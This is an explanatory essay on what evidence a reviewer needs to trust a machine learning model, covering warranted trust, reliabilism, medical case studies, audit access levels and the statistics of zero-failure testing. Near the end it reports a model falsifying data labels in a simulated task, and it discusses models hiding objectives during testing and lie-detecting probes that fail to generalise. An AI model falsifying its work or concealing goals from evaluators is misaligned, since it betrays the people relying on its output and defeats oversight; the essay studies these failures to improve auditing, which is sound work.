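# What a reviewer must understand about a machine learning model to trust it

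## The reviewer's task and what justified trust means

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by a programmer. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to look for tumours in scans. Almost a billion people use the general-purpose kind, which includes chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers.

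Few people who depend on a model can check it themselves, so a reviewer has to judge whether they can rely on it. The reviewer might work for a regulator, a certification body, an outside evaluation firm or the company that built the model. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) describe an audit as an independent assessment of evidence against standards fixed in advance. They add that outsiders tend to discount a company's internal reviews, partly because the company rarely shares the results.

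With ordinary software, the reviewer could read the rules and compare them with what the program should do. A trained model instead consists of numbers, often billions of them, with no written rules.

### How a model gets its rules

In the most common arrangement, supervised learning, developers collect a large set of inputs paired with correct outputs, such as scans with their diagnoses. The model starts as a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions with random numbers in it. These numbers are the weights. For each example the training program computes the model's output, measures how far it falls from the correct one, and works out for every weight how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. The program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that shrinks the error:

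new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

After enough repetitions, most outputs are correct, but nobody has decided what any particular weight should be. Developers build language models by the same kind of adjustment on a far larger scale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

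A toy case shows what the numbers do. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, imagines an image classifier whose training pictures contain no orange objects except basketballs. Give it two inputs, each between 0 and 1: *o*, how orange the object is, and *r*, how round. Suppose that training left it with these values:

h₁ = max(0, 2*o* − 0.6)

h₂ = max(0, 2*r* − 0.6)

score = 3h₁ + 0.1h₂ − 1

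A score above zero means "basketball". The multipliers 2, 2, 3 and 0.1 are weights, which are fixed after training. People usually count the constants 0.6 and 1 as weights too. The intermediate values h₁ and h₂ are activations, which change with every picture. A basketball with *o* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.9 produces activations of 1.0 and 1.2 and a score of 2.12. A white football with *o* = 0 and *r* = 0.9 scores −0.88. Both answers are correct. But a traffic cone with *o* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.2 scores 2, so the model misclassifies it as a basketball. Test pictures from the same collection as the training pictures would not expose this error, because the collection has no traffic cones.

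A feature is a property of the input that a model detects and uses. Orangeness is a feature of this classifier. Roundness barely qualifies, because the classifier detects it through h₂ but the weight of 0.1 gives it almost no influence on the answer. (Engineers also call the raw inputs *o* and *r* "input features", whether or not the model uses them.) An internal feature is the trace that a feature leaves in the activations. For orangeness, this is the value of h₁.

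Real networks stack many layers of such units, called neurons. In an image model, the early layers may respond to edges while deeper ones combine edges into faces. A single neuron often encodes several features at once, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains, so a reviewer can't count on finding a separate unit like h₁ for each feature. The concept of a feature is itself unsettled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, calls it "central yet elusive", and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists the idea that networks store internal variables in their activations among the field's informal working assumptions. A reviewer who cites an internal feature as evidence relies on that assumption.

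### Trust, trustworthiness and warranted trust

Lipton distinguishes several things people may mean when they say they trust a model. If trust is confidence that the model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and nobody needs to look inside it, a view with serious defenders. Some people may only mean that they feel at ease with a model they understand. Others mean confidence that the model will serve their real aims where these differ from the training objective. For instance, a crime-forecasting model may predict accurately without accounting for racial bias in its data or its own effect on where police patrol. Trust can also mean willingness to hand over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Handing over control makes the results no worse if the model errs only where people would too, but someone should keep supervising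 it if it fails on cases that people find easy.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives an account of trust that accommodates most of these. It starts with trust between people, where A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's interest and accepts being vulnerable to what B does. Trust in this sense requires risk. A loan officer who relies on a credit score trusts it, because the applicant may default. A volunteer who tells an experimenter that she trusts a model on a trivial task does not, because nothing happens to her if the model fails.

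They then argue that a person always trusts a model with something in particular, which they call a contract. The contract might be high accuracy, equal treatment of two groups, or privacy. It can be explicit or implicit, but they insist that any discussion of trust must state both the contract and its context. Context matters because a model that classifies typical medical samples well may do badly on samples unlike its training data. For a reviewer, the stated contract is the safety claim, the exact statement someone wants endorsed.

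A model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Trust is a person's attitude toward the model, and either can exist without the other. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. Their test is to change the model's real ability to keep the contract and see whether the trust changes too. For example, a user who trusts a model because it has an attractive interface would still trust it if its predictions were ruined and the interface stayed the same. That trust is unwarranted even if the original model happens to be excellent.

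Warranted trust is reliance on a model for a stated purpose, backed by evidence that the model will do what its developer claims. That evidence must be of a kind that would have looked different if the claim were false. Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of it, using the example of a doctor whom patients trust either for a long history of correct diagnoses or for reasoning that cites respectable studies. For a model, a track record is behavioural evidence, which comes from inputs and outputs alone. Assessing the model's reasoning calls for internal evidence, which comes from weights, activations or gradients.

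The reviewer and the person who trusts the model are often different people. An expert who inspects a model for the public may bear none of the risk, much as a teacher grades students without depending on them. The public then relies on the expert's verdict. It seems to follow that the public's trust is warranted only if the verdict depends on the model and the public's reliance depends on the verdict. If the reviewer would have approved any model, the public's trust is unwarranted, however good the model is.

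### Three kinds of safety claim

Safety claims differ in what it would take to refute them, and so in what it takes to support them.

The mildest concern average performance on a known population. "This model misreads at most 5% of scans from this hospital's patients" is such a claim, and a single misread scan does not refute it. Many fairness claims have the same form. One common measure is the gap between a model's average output for two groups,

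gap = | average of f(x) in group 1 − average of f(x) in group 0 |

where f(x) is the model's output for person x, and a claim might put a ceiling on it. New York City is among the bodies that ask for this sort of thing: it requires bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

A harder kind of claim sets a limit on a model's failures under changed conditions. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, say such a claim must specify the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the criterion for passing, and the conditions. For example, an image classifier might have to keep a stated minimum accuracy when random noise of a stated severity degrades the pictures. Passing that test would not show that the classifier stays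 accurate in fog. Owotogbe and colleagues name Article 15 of the EU's AI Act as a source of such demands, since it requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Using a model can change the conditions that produced its data. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients with asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. The pattern in the records was real, but if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care most urgently, asthma patients might have received less of the treatment that kept their risk down. A claim about the model's average performance on the old records could be true without helping these patients.

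Then there are claims that a hidden fault or objective is absent. Examples are that no secret phrase switches off a chatbot's safeguards, or that a model does not pursue a goal it conceals during testing. These are worst-case claims: they say that a fault occurs on no relevant input, so one counterexample refutes them and no number of clean results amounts to a proof. (Showing that a model *has* some dangerous ability is much easier, since one demonstration will do.)

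In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) survey 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and argue that governance now calls for claims of this kind. Their main cases include the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53. This is an interpretation offered in a position paper, and they concede that a developer may satisfy the letter of a statute with documentation or self-attestation. Their sorting of claims is still useful. They hold that behavioural evidence is enough to establish bounds on bias and robustness but not the absence of hidden objectives. On robustness, this looks right only for the conditions that someone has tested.

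### What a reviewer can look at

Casper and colleagues distinguish levels of access by what the reviewer may see and do. The levels for the basketball classifier are as follows.

| Access | What the reviewer gets | What it could show about the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black-box") | Answers to inputs of the reviewer's choice | The mistake on traffic cones, if the reviewer thinks of trying one |
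| Partial internals ("grey-box") | Some intermediate values, such as scores or activations | The cone scores almost as high as the basketball, and h₁ is 1.0 for both |
| Full internals ("white-box") | All weights, activations and gradients, and freedom to retrain the model | Orangeness carries a weight of 3 and roundness 0.1; forcing h₁ to zero removes every "basketball" answer |
| Documents about training ("outside-the-box") | Data, methods, code, the developer's own test results | Every orange object in the training pictures was a basketball |

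The first three levels are cumulative, while a developer can grant or withhold documents at any level. With a large model, each level also allows techniques that the toy doesn't need. Output probabilities let a reviewer estimate how often a behaviour occurs from fewer samples. Gradients can guide an automated search towards inputs that make the model fail, and retraining the model on new data can reveal abilities that don't appear in normal use. Even with these techniques, a reviewer can't read a model with billions of weights the way they can read three lines of arithmetic.

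Papers use these labels inconsistently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data as part of white-box access, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says white-box access typically excludes it. The forensics paper also uses "grey-box" for access to logs and prompts without any view of the model's internals, which is nearly the opposite of the table's usage. A reviewer who reports "white-box access" should therefore list what it included. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) would add time to that list, because evaluators with three weeks or less can seldom design new tests or rerun failed ones. In practice, reviewers often get much less access than the table allows.

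How much the deeper levels help depends on the claim. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks, called probes, to do the reviewer's work, and varied how much of the target model each probe could access and how many queries it got. One task was to estimate the fairness gap of 1,650 small classifiers. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense, since the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, and the outputs were available without access to internals.

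Another task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random dishonest case as more suspicious than a random honest one, where guessing scores 0.5. Probes given only yes-or-no answers stayed at 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Access to both scores and activations added about 0.19 on average.

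The third task is the closest to finding a hidden fault. Four language models were instructed to deceive, and the probes had to distinguish their lies from honest replies. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals, the probes averaged 0.90. With 100 transcripts and the activations of a single layer, they reached 0.92. But when Goyal and colleagues tested probes with full access and the most data on kinds of lie absent from their training data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for two of the models the probes did no better than chance on one kind of lie. On that kind, more access to the internals made the results slightly worse, plausibly because the probes had fitted to features specific to the lies in their training data. The experimenters also had labelled examples of lying to train on, while a reviewer who has to certify that a model has no hidden fault may have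 no examples of the fault.

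## Whether a reliable record is enough without understanding

If a good track record were enough to justify trust, a reviewer could leave most of a model's internals alone. The argument that it is enough runs as follows:

1. A person is justified in believing something if a reliable process produced the belief.
2. A reviewer can show from outside that a model is reliable.
3. So the reviewer need not understand how the model works.

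People often trust other machines on their record, without understanding how they work. Few heart patients could explain a pacemaker's circuit, but Shen (2022) points out in *Trust in AI* that they check their pulse after receiving one and then gradually stop worrying about it.

### Reliability as a source of justification

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed reliabilism, the claim that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. He compared such a process to an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good too, but a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

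Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied the idea to computer simulations. A large simulation runs through more steps than anyone could check, so if justification required checking every step, nobody could justifiably believe a simulated result. Their alternative, computational reliabilism, holds that researchers are justified in believing a result if the simulation behind it is reliable. They list four sources of evidence for reliability:

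- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations its designers wrote down. Validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models of the same thing and look for results that all of them share. In Durán and Formanek's example, two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although one had 5 to 10% more of the population infected.
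- **A history of successes and failures.** Techniques that have worked before bring some credit with them.
- **Expert knowledge.** This is the weakest source on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Durán and Formanek are stricter than Goldman in one respect. Goldman holds that a reliable process justifies a belief even if nobody has shown that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek also want reasons for trusting the sources, since a simulation that needs random numbers is useless if its random-number generator is faulty. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. A reviewer needs the stricter standard, because the public's trust in an approved model isn't warranted if the model merely happens to be reliable.

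Some of this applies poorly to trained models. Verification compares a program with equations, but nobody wrote equations for what a trained model should compute. Agreement among several models is also weaker evidence when they learned from the same data, because they may share its faults.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, restates the theory for machine learning: an output is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it. By "reliable" he means that the algorithm would produce true outputs most of the time over an appropriate range of cases, not just that it has done so in the past. He sorts the evidence for reliability, which he calls reliability indicators, into three types: technical performance, including accuracy and tests on data unlike the training data; the scientific content built into the system, such as established theories and expert judgement; and scrutiny by the wider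 community through debate and replication. No single indicator is decisive, and he offers no method for weighing them.

Durán's main success story is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and helped to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers objected that the drug might weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The developers accepted limits on which patients should get it, and laboratory work continued. Durán then imagines a version of the system that had only found patterns in data, with no medical theory built in. He thinks researchers could still be justified in believing its suggestion after clinical trials and once it fitted with what else they knew about the disease.

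Shen goes further and argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. He defines trust in a model as an estimate of the probability that it will keep its contract, given the evidence about its behaviour:

P(model keeps the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

The contract consists of tasks and a population of inputs, and a program can compute success on it by running the model. Someone who can run the model on any data can therefore test the contract directly, without looking inside the model. Reading a complicated program is rarely enough to trust it, and programmers still run their code even after proving it correct.

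The conclusion follows from the definitions, but they assume that a reviewer can state the contract precisely and has samples from the population that matters. Shen concedes that reviewers often lack one or the other, and then have to infer how the model will behave from tests on other data. He also grants that looking inside the model can greatly reduce the data needed, and one of his examples of useful evidence is an analysis showing that an image model recognised chocolate sauce by the spoons in the picture. So interpretability is unnecessary for a reviewer who can already run every relevant test, but few reviewers can.

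### The comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex John London has defended opaque medical models by comparing them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they were right to, because they had good evidence that it did. Shen uses the same comparison, but to argue that nobody should approve a drug without a trial just because its mechanism seems plausible.

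Both points seem correct, but a drug trial is a demanding standard. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the drug at random and then measure what happens to the patients. Developers usually test a model on stored records, which show what happened to people under whatever treatment they received. A high score on those records is closer to a good laboratory result than to a successful trial. Anyone who relies on the comparison with aspirin should ask for evidence from the model's actual use.

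A drug also stays the same molecule, whereas developers keep changing their models. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a doctor who enters the same symptoms before and after an update and gets two different diagnoses. Two hospitals that retrain the same system on their own patients' data can also get different diagnoses for the same symptoms. Testing each version addresses only part of the problem, because doctors also learn from experience when to override a system. Hatherley cites evidence that after an update, the combined performance of people and model can drop sharply until the people relearn this. A reliable record therefore applies to one version of the model and depends partly on the people who use it.

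### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a project in the United States tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, told the story in 2015. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted patient characteristics. (AUC is another name for AUROC. Here it measures how well the model ranks patients who died above survivors.)

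The project had also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, and the researchers could see that this was medically backwards. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average.

A made-up example shows why more testing on the same records would not have helped. Suppose that 11% of all patients die, that 5% of patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, and that 20% of them would die if sent home. A model that predicts 5% for asthma patients matches the records, and it will match every new batch from the same hospitals. But the hospital is deciding whom to send home, so it needs the 20% figure, which the records don't contain because nobody sent these patients home.

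The high AUC accurately measured how well the model ranked patients under existing care, but it did not show how one group would fare without that care. The researchers found the fault in the rule-based system and inferred that the neural networks must have learned it too, which was likely but unconfirmed.

In the end the researchers chose logistic regression. It had learned the same pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight. They could have repaired the networks as well, for example by retraining them without the asthma information, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. Perhaps pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, and the networks had learned that pregnancy was protective.

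A reliabilist can reasonably reply that a model is reliable only for a particular purpose, and that the networks were unreliable for deciding whom to admit. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, similarly argues that a later pneumonia model is correct for a health insurer, who wants to predict outcomes under normal care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. Durán also accepts that the model's statistics were accurate. He attributes the problem to a mismatch of assumptions, because doctors expected a prediction that assumed the same level of care for everyone.

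This preserves the principle that reliable processes justify belief. It gives less support to the claim that a reviewer can establish reliability from outside, because the usual outside evidence was all misleading. Even agreement among models would have misled the reviewer, because the rule-based system, the logistic regression and a new model that Caruana and colleagues trained in 2015 all learned that asthma was protective.

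### The COVID-19 X-ray classifiers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained models to detect the disease from chest X-rays and reported excellent results. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) investigated several of these models and traced the results partly to how their developers had assembled the data. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) describes a set-up in which the images of patients without COVID-19 came from the US National Institutes of Health and the images of patients with it came from a separate collection on GitHub. Any consistent difference between the two collections then predicts the diagnosis. If the test images come from the same two collections, a model that has learned to tell the collections apart will still score well.

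The models did worse on images from new sources, which suggested that they had learned something peculiar to the original images but did not show what it was. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek then produced saliency maps, which highlight the regions of an image that matter most to a model's output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. The Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school at the University of Washington, said the models had ignored clinically significant signs and relied instead on features such as text markers.

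Saliency maps alone would be weak evidence. Hatherley cites experiments in which such tools gave explanations that seemed reassuring even for untrained models. But the team also altered the images, by hand and with image-generating software. Vandenburgh reports that the models did worse on images that combined healthy lungs with background features from COVID-19 patients. This is a behavioural test, since it only compares inputs with outputs, but the maps had helped the team choose which inputs to try.

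It isn't clear that the fault hurt anyone. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts that could lead to misdiagnosis* reported that several hospitals had installed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought that clinical use was rare or nonexistent, because doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests.

This case is easier for a reliabilist than the pneumonia case because testing on data from elsewhere, which is on Durán's list of indicators, exposed the problem. DeGrave and colleagues call for such external validation. But testing the pneumonia model on another hospital's records would not have exposed its problem if that hospital also sent asthma patients to intensive care.

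### An accurate classifier that nobody should believe

Durán's 2025 chapter tests the theory on a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using more than 1,850 identity photographs. The network achieved an AUC of 0.954. Durán reads this as about 95% of faces classified correctly, but AUC measures ranking, not the share of correct answers. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give. This suggests that the original network had detected some real difference between the two sets of photographs, but it doesn't show that the difference had anything to do with crime.

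Durán concludes that this network's output doesn't justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. The network's categories had no connection to research on crime, and what counts as a crime depends on law and society. He doesn't think looking inside the network would have helped, because identifying the calculations that produced an output can't show that the output is true.

His verdict is surely right, but it is hard to reconcile with his definition of reliability. He doubts that the network would stay accurate on a larger and more varied set of photographs. If he is right, better testing would have been enough to reject it. If the network would stay accurate, then it produces true outputs most of the time and counts as reliable, so his objection must rest on something else. His demand for scientific content looks like a demand for some understanding of the subject, rather than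 of the network's internals.

He also dismisses looking inside the model too quickly. Knowing which calculations produced an output can give someone a reason to stop believing it, as the X-ray maps did, even though it may not justify believing it. He acknowledges in a footnote that defenders of such explanations could make this argument.

Newer models may also be right for the wrong reasons. The lie-detecting probes that Goyal, Cen and Ho trained in 2026 are a likely example, since they did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie.

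### Whether a correct answer could easily have been wrong

Vandenburgh thinks reliabilism sets the wrong standard for trust. He holds that a model deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. Someone who looks at a clock stopped at 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14 has a true belief and a decent reason for it, but they don't know the time, because they would have believed the same thing a minute later.

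Many philosophers explain this with what they call the safety condition: a person's belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. ("Safety" here has nothing to do with preventing harm.) To state it more exactly, let *w* be the actual situation and *d* a measure of how different two situations are. Then

a belief is safe in *w* if it is true in every situation *w′* where *d*(*w*, *w′*) < ε and the person still holds it,

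with ε setting how different a situation can be and still count. For a model's output, the situations to check are the similar ones in which the model gives the same output. Suppose an X-ray classifier uses the space above the patient's shoulders and correctly reports COVID-19. A healthy patient in the same position could have triggered the same report, so the belief isn't safe.

The measure *d* is hard to define. If a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, almost every pixel in the image changes even though the situation is nearly the same. Vandenburgh concludes that we can't use distance between images as a measure of distance between situations, and he leaves a formal measure to future work. Until someone supplies one, a reviewer has to judge which situations are close enough to matter.

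Safety also demands less understanding than one might expect. Vandenburgh gives a tiny model that has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1. It receives *x* and an irrelevant second input *y*, also 0 or 1, and calculates

*z* = *x* + 0.3*xy*

The model reports 1 if *z* is above 0.5. When *x* is 0, *z* is 0, and when *x* is 1, *z* is either 1 or 1.3, depending on *y*. The model's answers are safe because they are always right, although an accurate account of the calculation would mention *y*. Reliance on an irrelevant feature such as *y* is therefore only a sign that something may be wrong. A safe model also doesn't have to withstand every deliberate trick, since people can be tricked too. It only has to withstand the tricks that are likely to occur where people use it.

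A reliabilist can reply that, on Durán's propensity view, reliability already covers cases that haven't happened but might, so tests on edited images, unfamiliar hospitals or unusual patients count as evidence of reliability. On this view, a wrong feature matters only if it would produce wrong answers in use. If the safety condition concerns how a model behaves in nearby situations, a reviewer can check it by testing the model in those situations, and both sides will ask for many of the same tests.

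Reliabilists and their critics still disagree about some cases. Vandenburgh mentions bird classifiers that use the background, so that water suggests a gull and land suggests a warbler. Such a model can be very accurate because gulls are usually near water, but it would call a warbler at the water's edge a gull. A reliabilist can accept this for a bird survey in which only the totals matter. But a court wouldn't hold a bus company liable for a crash just because the company runs 80% of the city's buses, even though that verdict would probably be true. The court needs evidence about that particular crash. When someone acts on a model's verdict about one person, that person can reasonably ask for evidence about their own case.

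A model's reliability can also vary greatly with the group of cases in which it is measured. Vandenburgh imagines a detector that mistakes SARS, a related disease, for COVID-19. Suppose it makes no other mistakes and a hospital uses it to test 1,000 people, of whom 100 have COVID-19, 50 have SARS and the rest have neither. It classifies 950 people correctly, or 95%. But of the 150 people it reports as having COVID-19, only 100, or 67%, have the disease. Hatherley makes the more general point that a model may beat doctors across the population but not in one community or patient group, and that there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons. A precise safety claim helps by specifying which figure the reviewer is endorsing, but it doesn't settle which group's error rate applies to a patient who belongs to several.

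### Reasons that people can contest

Suppose a bank's model is right about 95% of loan applicants but turns down a woman because her file contains someone else's debts. The model's overall accuracy doesn't help her. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* notes that an applicant who learns that a refusal rests on a flawed premise can contest that premise and may get the decision overturned. The reasons can also affect whether a decision is legal, and an employer's model with an accurate record could still reject candidates because of their race.

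A reliabilist can answer that reliabilism is about when to believe an output, while the applicant's complaint is about what the bank owes her. The bank could be justified in believing its model and still have a duty to give reasons. Vandenburgh resists separating the two questions so cleanly, because much of the moral criticism of such decisions starts from the complaint that the model judges people badly.

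A reviewer can also find some reasons for a decision without examining the model's internals. Hatherley quotes one such explanation, in which a bank refused a loan because the applicant earned £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. A reviewer can find this by changing the income and running the model again. The explanation would help an applicant whose income was recorded wrongly, but it wouldn't reveal that the model also used her postcode as a stand-in for race unless someone thought to vary the postcode too.

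An explanation of a model's decision may not give the true reasons for it. Agarwal, Melnick and Caruana wrote in 2021 that explanations that approximate a neural network with a simpler model often don't match what the network computes. An applicant who contests such an explanation may be disputing a reason that played no part in the decision.

### Models built to be read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should avoid this problem by building interpretable models from the start, at least for high-stakes decisions. She says that an explanation of an opaque model can't match the model everywhere, because an explanation that did would be the model itself. She also says that opaque models often aren't noticeably more accurate on data made up of meaningful measurements.

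The 2015 pneumonia study supports her on the second point. Caruana and colleagues used a model of the form

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each xⱼ is one fact about the patient, such as age, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how that fact raises or lowers the risk score, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. The function g puts the predicted probability on a scale where the contributions add up. A doctor can look at every curve and a coloured grid for each pair. On 4,352 test patients, the model's AUC was 0.858, slightly above the 0.849 of the best opaque model in the comparison. On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the two were practically equal at 0.783 and 0.784. The comparison left out neural networks, but they had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which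 would put them roughly level with the readable model.

Reading the curves revealed other problems besides the one with asthma. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate curve looked odd because 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. Apparently the records used zero for any normal or unmeasured value.

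Someone still had to know enough medicine to find these curves suspicious, and the suspicion about chest pain needed further investigation before anyone changed the model. The method also depends on inputs that mean something to a doctor. The pneumonia model had 46 of them, such as age and blood pressure. An X-ray consists of pixels, and a doctor would learn nothing from a separate curve for the brightness of each one. Image models also use some patterns that people can't see.

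### What the dispute comes down to

Both sides can agree that a model which uses the wrong features is dangerous when that leads to wrong answers in situations that might really arise, and that reviewers should test for this. The reliabilist seems to be right that sound evidence of reliability is enough to support a claim about an error rate in a stated population and for a stated use. The bus case suggests that a claim that each individual verdict is fit to act on requires more than that.

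The harder disagreement is over how a reviewer finds out which situations to test. Once the pneumonia researchers had read the asthma rule, they could have checked whether the neural networks had learned it too by changing the asthma entry in a patient's file and comparing the predictions. They kept the networks away from patients because the networks might have other faults that nobody had thought of. Reliability indicators are strongest against failures that somebody has anticipated or that turn up in ordinary use, and the researchers were afraid to put the networks into ordinary use. If a careful trial can reveal failures before they do much harm, reviewers can come to trust a model as people came to trust aspirin. Otherwise they need some way of knowing what to look for, which the pneumonia researchers got by reading a simpler model trained on the same data.

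## What tests of behaviour cannot establish

If a reviewer tests a model 10,000 times without seeing a failure, that is evidence that the model is reliable, but it doesn't prove that the model never fails. Engineers have long used this kind of evidence. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes zero-failure testing, in which a device receives a reliability rating if it passes a set number of trials without a fault. The same arithmetic works for a trained model if some demanding assumptions hold.

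### The failure rate that a clean record allows

Suppose that a model fails on a fraction *p* of its uses. A test picked at random from those uses passes with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, the probability that all *n* of them pass is

P(no failures in *n* tests) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would make the clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

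*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small. This shortcut is called the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million uses |
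|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 57,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail 3,000 times in ten million uses, which is not many uses for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. To lower that limit to one expected failure, the reviewer needs about three times as many clean tests as there will be uses.

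The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above 0.03% would have failed at least one of the 10,000 tests more than 95% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.03%. A model that fails on 0.01% of uses has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and it would still fail about 1,000 times in ten million uses.

### How the assumptions fail

The bound holds only if the tests are independent, if they come from the conditions in which people will use the model, and if whoever marks them notices every failure.

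Tests often aren't independent because their writers produce many variants of one template, and a model that passes one variant will probably pass the others. A standard correction divides the number of tests by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 10,000 tests are then worth about 2,900, and the upper limit rises from 0.03% to roughly 0.1%. (Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model for formal reports.) Interactive attacks are even easier to overcount. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, choosing each one in light of the last answer, has run one trial rather than a hundred.

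Published results don't always contain enough information to make the correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early chatbot. Claude 2 gave a harmful answer to four of 328 test prompts, or 1.2%. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the proportion of answers that were harmful, which is the rate users would care about.

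The assumption about conditions of use can fail even when the tests and the real task look almost identical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September 2026, reports an experiment by Apollo Research, an outside evaluation organisation. Apollo gave the model a simulated research task that involved labelling data. In 20,000 control runs, the prompt included an explanation of the harm inaccurate data would cause, and the model falsified no labels. By the rule of three, its rate of falsification was at most 0.015%. In 10,000 baseline runs without the explanation, it falsified labels 17 times, a rate of 0.17%, or about eleven times that limit. The limit therefore applied only to prompts that included the explanation.

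A model that passes every test under one set of conditions may still fail any number of times under another, unless something connects the two. For example, a million tests in English won't reveal a fault that appears only in Welsh. Kaur measured how closely two popular collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a scale of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against one another and less than 0.06 against the real queries. The low similarity to real queries is partly deliberate, because the collections imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. Whether they resemble real attacks is unknown, because there seems to be no large public collection to compare them with.

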